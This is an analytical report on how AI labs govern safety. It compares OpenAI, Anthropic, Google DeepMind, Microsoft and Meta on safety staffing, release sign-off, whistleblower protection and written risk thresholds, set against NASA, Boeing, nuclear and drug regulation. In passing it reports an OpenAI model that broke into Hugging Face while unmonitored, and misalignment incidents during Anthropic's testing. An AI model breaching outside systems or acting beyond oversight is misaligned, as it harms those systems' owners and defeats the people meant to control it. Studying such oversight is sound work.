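The Decoder's figure for the Anthropic Institute has the opposite problem. It includes economists who study jobs, so the number of people testing models for dangerous capabilities must be lower. Google's safety staff are even harder to count. Shah and Farquhar say that work under the company's safety framework began mostly within their own team and has since spread to a huge number of others. An engineer who spends one day a week on a misuse filter is doing safety work but won't appear in any safety team's headcount.

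Computing power would be a better measure for research that requires training or running large models. The Superalignment promise is the best-known public commitment of computing power to such research, and the evidence suggests that OpenAI broke it. The computing power that OpenAI now uses to monitor its agents does not make up for this. Monitoring is a routine part of operating agents, and a lab could do all of it while giving its alignment researchers very little computing power.

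### When a team disappears

When a lab disbands a safety team, critics usually conclude that safety has lost influence, while the company says it is moving the work closer to its products. Both have happened in other industries, and an organisation chart can't show which is happening at a lab.

In 2026 Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", repeating the complaint he made when he left two years earlier. He now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but he also ran one of OpenAI's safety teams and saw how the company allocated its resources. The Next Web objects that, after the latest change, no single team sees all the catastrophic risks together. If a model is slightly worrying in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, three leaders might each decide that their own part is acceptable.

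OpenAI's explanation is that safety staff have to keep up with research. In the July memo, which WIRED obtained, Chen wrote that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". People who work beside the developers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them, whereas a separate team that receives a finished model two weeks before launch can do little except object. Shah and Farquhar, whose lab kept its alignment team, offer some support for this. They think work on current Gemini models has a good chance of producing methods that also work on later ones.

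But the same memo can support the critics. If faster releases leave less time for testing, a company could slow down instead of reorganising its testers. And when one person runs both research and safety, that person settles disagreements between the two and may have research targets to meet.

The departures are also ambiguous. The Next Web cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026, including its chief revenue officer, so safety leaders were not the only ones leaving. One of Axios' sources described the wider changes as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Some people also continue their safety work at another lab. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Scandinaro made the opposite move. Frequent turnover still disrupts safety work, because a head of preparedness who stays for five months may not see a single model through from early training to release.

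Outsiders could distinguish integration from decline if they knew what had happened to a dissolved team's members and their work a year later. Integration would be the better description if most of the members still evaluated risks, had at least as much computing power and could still take a concern to the top of the company. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), OpenAI said it had given the members of Mission Alignment other roles, which shows only that they kept their jobs. Their former leader, Achiam, became chief futurist and left about five months later.

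OpenAI published an unusually detailed system card for Astra about a month after dividing up Preparedness. It also announced in August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and has since cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. So the reorganisation did not stop OpenAI from finding dangers or acting on them. The cancellation is stronger evidence of this than the August announcement, because the old team may have designed the tests and done much of the work behind the announcement.

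### Protection for staff who object

For years, many of OpenAI's former employees were not free to describe what went wrong there. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or mention that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

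Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that he had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. OpenAI said it had never used this power. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, and it allowed the people who had signed them to raise safety concerns.

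These agreements also make the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 poor evidence that they were satisfied with its safety work.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws are insufficient because they protect people who report crimes, but many dangerous decisions at an AI lab are legal.

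California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. Since January 2026 it has protected certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate, and labs may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

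SB 53's main weakness is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day. The lead could probably have reported a danger under SB 53. Coxon probably could not, even though a pretraining researcher may be among the first to see what a new model can do. The law also does not protect employees who take a warning to the press.

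European rules are broader in both respects. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, whatever their role, and it sometimes protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act. But it applies only to breaches of the law, so a European employee who reports a legal but reckless decision may have less protection than a safety researcher in California.

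Laws in older industries protect a wider range of workers. Since 1978, US law has protected nuclear workers who report safety violations, and since 2000 it has protected airline workers who do the same. Congress extended the aviation law to workers at aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A welder at a reactor or a mechanic at an airline can use these protections without belonging to a safety department. The protections work partly because both industries have detailed safety rules, so workers can report specific violations, whereas an AI researcher often has only the lab's own framework to cite.

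## Who can stop a launch: AI labs compared with NASA and Boeing

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe usually can't stop its release. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, senior executives or internal committees decide whether to release a model, on advice from specialists who work for the company.

### The sign-off chains in late 2026

When OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework*, it explained that its Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then tells leadership whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy. The group's members are company leaders from several departments. Under the framework, leadership can approve or reject their advice. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leadership rotates, with one-year terms. Its chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who has since left.

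The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until the company resolves the safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the board's duties when they let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. They secured 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions.

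A board can find it hard to use its legal authority over a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A committee that blocked a lucrative model could face similar pressure, although that dispute was not about a particular launch.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to meet Californian and European law, gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes. It also commits OpenAI to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what would change that judgement. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting that framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its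 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). No replacement had appeared by early December.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in-house experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. This version of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

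When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trustees in July, Anthropic (2026) said they were independent of its management and investors and owned no shares in the company. The trustees can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But the board and the trust have to approve the report itself only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the condition applies when a decision is based "partly" on marginal risk. The policy's wording is narrower and doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major.

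The arrangement does let a willing chief executive act quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company was pausing general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have published less about who decides. Their rows in this table follow the frameworks they issued in 2025.

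| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board's Safety and Security Committee | System card, but no full record of the group's advice |
| Anthropic | Experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust too when marginal risk plays a major role | System card, and a redacted Risk Report every three to six months |
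| Google DeepMind | Safety and responsibility staff | Internal councils of senior staff | Not spelled out | Test results, but no record of the councils' discussions |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not spelled out | Some test results, but no record of the decision |
| Meta | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership group | Not spelled out | Some test results, but no record of the decision |

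*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that in most cases it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company with good practices but a vague document would do badly. They also predate the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

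Companies do not always follow their written approval procedures. Microsoft once began testing GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

### Challenger: engineers who had to prove danger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing temperatures were forecast, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch.

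NASA's booster managers challenged the engineers' evidence, which was incomplete. The engineers had looked at flights with damaged O-rings and found no clear link with temperature, but they had not compared them with the undamaged flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later did so and found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

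Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then overruled their engineers and withdrew the advice not to launch, and NASA went ahead. A booster joint failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that a contractor normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. They could not, because nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had advised against launching, because the booster managers had not told them.

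OpenAI's written rules require proof of safety before a launch, as with Astra's safeguards. NASA also normally required proof of readiness, but that practice broke down in a meeting held under pressure to launch. AI labs don't publish what is said in their own launch meetings.

### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a warning sign because nothing terrible follows it. She rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

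The boosters' designers did not expect hot gas to erode the O-rings. Engineers first found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage and decided that the joint had enough margin to tolerate it, and NASA flew again. Later flights returned safely with more damage, and engineers and managers came to accept that too. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before, although few people in 1981 would have accepted the final level of damage.

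NASA repeated the pattern with foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. The design requirements did not allow foam to fall off and hit the shuttle, but foam came off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures. NASA came to treat the foam loss mainly as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece struck Columbia's left wing during launch.

AI labs could drift in a similar way, because most releases do not lead to a visible disaster. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the added risk to be minimal. Its next policy raised the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

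That explanation is plausible, and three days is trivial. Still, a company that fails to meet its own rule and then relaxes it is doing what Vaughan described on a small scale. Outsiders need to see every change to judge whether there is a trend. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with most new versions of its policy, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

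In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of incidents during testing.

### Columbia: a technical authority outside the schedule

After the foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage. Managers did not pursue the request, partly because they believed that foam could not endanger the shuttle. The engineers again had to prove that there was a danger, this time without the pictures that might have proved it. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

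The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff had attended important meetings but contributed little. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work, so they depended on the managers they were supposed to challenge. NASA had also granted more than 3,000 waivers for critical parts that did not meet its requirements, and over a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

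The investigators called for an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements. It alone could grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost, so its engineers could ask for pictures of a wing without worrying about the delay.

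### The 737 MAX: inspectors on the company's payroll

Aircraft makers need a certificate from the FAA, so the agency clearly had the power to block the 737 MAX. But the FAA has too few specialists to check every part of an airliner, and it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. Under an arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, the company's managers selected and supervised these employees.

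Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had learned of a serious problem in a 2012 simulator test, when a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating wrongly and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not.

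Boeing had surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of them and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with their work.

The people who test models at an AI lab are in a similar position to the Boeing employees who do certification work on behalf of the FAA, since their employer makes money from the product they assess. But no US agency has to certify a model before release, so the lab's evaluators are not acting for a regulator that could refuse approval.

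### Four tests of independence

These accidents suggest four tests for anyone who is supposed to be able to stop a launch. The person should have a budget that product managers can't cut and a boss who is not responsible for the launch date. The person should also be able to veto a launch, whereas Thiokol's engineers could only advise against one. The company should not be able to dismiss the person for using that veto.

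| Lab | Separate budget | Separate reporting line | Veto | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None disclosed | Only the board's committee | Only the board's committee | A policy against retaliation for raising concerns |
| Anthropic | None disclosed | Only the trust and the board | Arguably the Responsible Scaling Officer; otherwise the board, and sometimes the trust | A policy protecting staff who report breaches |
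| Google DeepMind | None disclosed | Partly: the responsibility team is moving to the policy and lobbying organisation | The internal councils | Nothing specific to release decisions |
| Microsoft | None disclosed | Partly: the deciding executives run AI governance | Those executives | A policy protecting staff who report concerns |
| Meta | None disclosed | None disclosed | The leadership group | Nothing specific to release decisions |

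None of the five demonstrably meets the budget test. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for ensuring that the work has enough resources, which helps but doesn't remove the money from the chief executive's control.

Most of the separate reporting lines are at board level. Directors and trustees meet occasionally and depend on management for much of what they know, as NASA's senior officials did in 1986. Below the board, OpenAI's safety teams report to a vice president who also runs research, so the staff most likely to notice a problem have the least independence.

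Anthropic's policy is ambiguous about who can veto a launch. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide jointly, and the officer's duties include approving relevant deployments. Read literally, this means either could block a launch, but the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. He is senior enough to contradict the chief executive, but he also leads research that the company needs to sell.

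Anthropic has the most detailed protections for staff who object. They can anonymously report a possible breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the people who can receive reports must include an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they must also include a board member. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. These rules do not protect the officer's own job.

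OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and said their contacts with outside organisations had been part of their jobs. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes.

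This is one side of the dispute and does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for raising a safety concern. The letter's broader complaint is that remaining staff can't tell which outside contacts are allowed. A policy against retaliation protects employees much less when they don't know what else might get them fired.

### The case for staying close to the product

Labs can reply that an independent inspector lacks the information and early influence that staff gain by working beside the developers. In an otherwise critical account of OpenAI's reorganisation, The Next Web acknowledges that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

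The 737 MAX case supports part of this argument. The FAA could block the plane but lacked the crucial test result, which people inside Boeing had. An AI regulator equally removed from a lab's internal work could approve a dangerous model without knowing what to ask.

But those Boeing employees had the information and a formal role in safety, and the FAA still did not hear about the test. People close to the work can also come to share the assumptions behind it. Few people could have been closer to OpenAI's product than its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Constantin, he said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it underestimated what the model could do.

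Safety staff can work closely with developers and still be independent, because their independence depends much more on who pays, promotes and can fire them than on where they sit. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health who work alongside its projects, but it funds them separately and lets them take disagreements up their own chain of command. A lab could copy this by keeping evaluators with the model developers while the board set the evaluators' budget and approved any dismissal of their leader. The lab would still have to decide when that leader could refuse a launch, and how much evidence of danger would justify refusing or how much evidence of safety would be needed to proceed.

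## Written thresholds for release compared with licensing in nuclear power, aviation and medicine

A lab's safety framework is a written policy that sets out how much evidence a launch needs, which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both companies promised that if a model proved able to do something dangerous, they would put certain protections in place before going further.

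A framework should connect a model's test scores to a release decision in six steps. Staff identify a risk and work out how someone could cause the harm. They set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes much more likely. They evaluate new models against the threshold. If a model has reached it, the lab adds the safeguards the framework requires. Specialists then judge how much risk remains with those safeguards working, and senior staff decide whether to release the model.

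### One threshold in three frameworks

Help with biological or chemical weapons is among the most common risks in the frameworks, but labs define it differently. METR quotes OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds, and Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Lab and version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Duty at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025 |
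| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people when connected to equipment | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Write a safety case, which an internal body must accept before general release |

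Google DeepMind replaced version 3.0 with version 3.1 in 2026, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework.

Any threshold about "help" needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares the model's effects with a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed baseline matters because a lab that compared each model with its rivals' latest would keep finding that the new model added little, even as the total danger grew. None of these thresholds sets a numerical limit on help.

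Anthropic has found it hard to tell when a model crosses the lower threshold. By February 2026 its models were passing most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that a user could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial and reports that the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

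Anthropic had already been cautious in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model needed them. The safeguards include classifiers that check requests and answers, exemptions for vetted users, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it treated Astra as "High" in biology. Both labs added safeguards when they could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, which puts part of the burden of proof on the maker.

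It is less clear how good the safeguards have to be. The critical online forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the measures OpenAI lists against misuse but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Under its policy for the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past a model's safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. That would probably require security near the fourth level of a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic could therefore follow its own policy and still release a model with less protection than it thinks the world needs.

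### How binding the promises are

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The May 2025 version of the promise left room for temporary measures. If the company could not introduce stronger safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" (Anthropic).

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. The company now commits only to measures it expects to achieve alone, and says of its more ambitious recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politicians had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness and economic growth. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide; RAND, for example,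 had described its top level of security as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this had not yet happened.

The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic openly rejected the option of keeping its promise on paper by defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet. But outsiders can rely very little on a limit that a company may remove as its models approach it, and Anthropic made the change when the old rules were starting to matter. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

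Anthropic's current threshold for automated research leaves even more to judgement. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. If the effective computing power behind models normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

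On 10 November the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

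Anthropic does not have to stop when a model crosses this threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has promised to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also promised to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind with weak safeguards. A limit would be most useful in that kind of race, but also hardest for one company to keep.

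Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, as it did in November. It also sets public goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. One was to develop an in-house method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that non-binding goals can produce real work, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

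OpenAI had made its requirements depend on its rivals ten months before Anthropic did. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it might adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. A news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), linked the policy change to growing pressure to release models quickly.

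These conditions should prevent OpenAI from lowering its standards in secret or all the way to a rival's level. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, the whole group's standards could gradually weaken.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also lower its risk of being fined by making fewer or weaker commitments in its framework.

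*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes another legal route. American courts do not always accept an industry's custom as a defence against negligence. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Going without one was common at the time, but the court ruled this way because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo lost without it. A lab that ignored a published AI safety standard might not be able to defend itself by showing that its rivals ignored it too.

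### Scores and unannounced changes

Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve companies' frameworks on weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 judgements. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in risk governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%. It was narrowest in risk analysis, where the methods are still immature and the scores were 39% and 17%.

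All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, whereas aircraft designers have the one-in-a-billion target. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

The criteria came from a framework that Siméon Campos, one of the study's researchers, had proposed with others. A low score therefore partly reflects how far a company's document differs from SaferAI's idea of good risk management.

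Companies also change the documents after publishing them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether the company had disclosed it in its own account of the revision.

In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies failed to identify 64% of the 392 important changes under a strict standard, and 30% under a lenient one that gave credit for mentioning the general type of commitment. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions.

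About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share to about 48%. Under the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

Google DeepMind once cited a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. It later removed the number, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version when it revises its policy, but not for the February 2026 rewrite. Zhu found 86 important changes in that rewrite. In its account of the changes, Anthropic did not identify 58 of them by a strict standard, or 27 by a lenient one.

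The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% one because the coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, which affects only the 64% figure. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu cautions that an unidentified change does not prove that a company meant to hide it.

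SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of making an important change to its framework. Zhu argues that the law should also require a list of the changes, since a justification may not show what the company changed.

### Industries where the maker must prove safety first

Anthropic worries that a careful company will lose to a careless one. That risk is much smaller where every maker needs a licence. Boeing cannot overtake Airbus by skipping certification, because neither can sell airlines an uncertified passenger jet.

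**Nuclear power in Britain.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases were formally introduced to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A company that wants to run a reactor identifies the hazards and explains how the design and operating rules control each one. It must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The company needs the regulator's permission at important stages, such as loading fuel, and must keep the case up to date until it has dismantled the plant.

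The argument in a safety case matters as much as the evidence. A company that cites successful pump tests as evidence that a reactor will stay cool also has to explain why the tests represent the conditions of a real accident. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for drawing a claim about cyberattacks from evidence without explaining why the evidence supports it.

**Probabilistic risk assessment.** Reactor engineers also estimate how often accidents would happen. They list the events that could start an accident, follow what happens if each safety system works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail on one of every 1,000 such occasions, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The expected frequency of that accident is

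1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 200,000 years

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can add up the estimated frequencies of all the accident paths that end in serious damage to a reactor's core and compare the total with its benchmark of about one event in 10,000 years. The calculation supports a licence application, but the commission also requires specific safety features whatever the estimate.

Calculated risks can be badly wrong if one cause disables several systems at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011. Reviewers of the first full American assessment of nuclear risk, published in 1975, concluded that it had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The assessment was more useful for finding weaknesses than for calculating the total risk. It correctly drew attention to small coolant leaks and human error, which contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

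A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer and the FAA establish which rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for any new feature that existing rules do not cover. The two sides agree on how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule. The manufacturer then does analyses, ground tests and flight tests, and the FAA issues the certificate only if it finds that the design complies and has no unsafe feature. Later design changes also need approval, and the FAA can order repairs to aircraft already in service.

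**Drugs.** Under a 1938 US law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for better data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

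In 1962 Congress required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before it could be sold, and required companies to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked. A company now usually begins with laboratory and animal tests. It then tries the drug on a small group of people, often fewer than 100, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands. The FDA can stop a trial, and it reviews the results before deciding whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the proposed use.

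| System | What the maker must show | Main steps | Who decides | What happens if evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear safety case | Risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Identify hazards, argue that each is under control, keep the case current | The nuclear regulator | The plant does not get permission for the next stage |
| US reactor licence with probabilistic risk assessment | The plant meets safety rules, and severe accidents are rare enough | Trace accident paths, estimate how often each would occur, add safety features | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission can refuse a licence |
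| Aircraft type certificate | The design meets all applicable rules | Agree on rules and methods, analyse and test the design | The FAA | The manufacturer does not get a certificate |
| New US drug | The drug is safe and effective for a stated use | Laboratory and animal tests, trials in people, FDA review | The FDA | The company cannot sell the drug |
| AI safety framework | The model is below a threshold or has adequate safeguards, by the lab's own standard | Name a risk, set a threshold, evaluate, add safeguards, judge the remaining risk | The lab's senior executives or committees | The lab chooses whether to test more, add safeguards, delay or release |

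Regulators make mistakes too, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before Fukushima that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. Licensing can also keep useful products from people who need them. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 drug law, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law was largely responsible.

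### Whether the comparison is fair

A drugmaker seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular disease, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so nobody could list every use and prove that each one is safe. Kierans and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already deals with this with two categories. It classes AI systems as "high-risk" mainly by their intended use, such as choosing job candidates, but imposes separate duties on general-purpose models because of their capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

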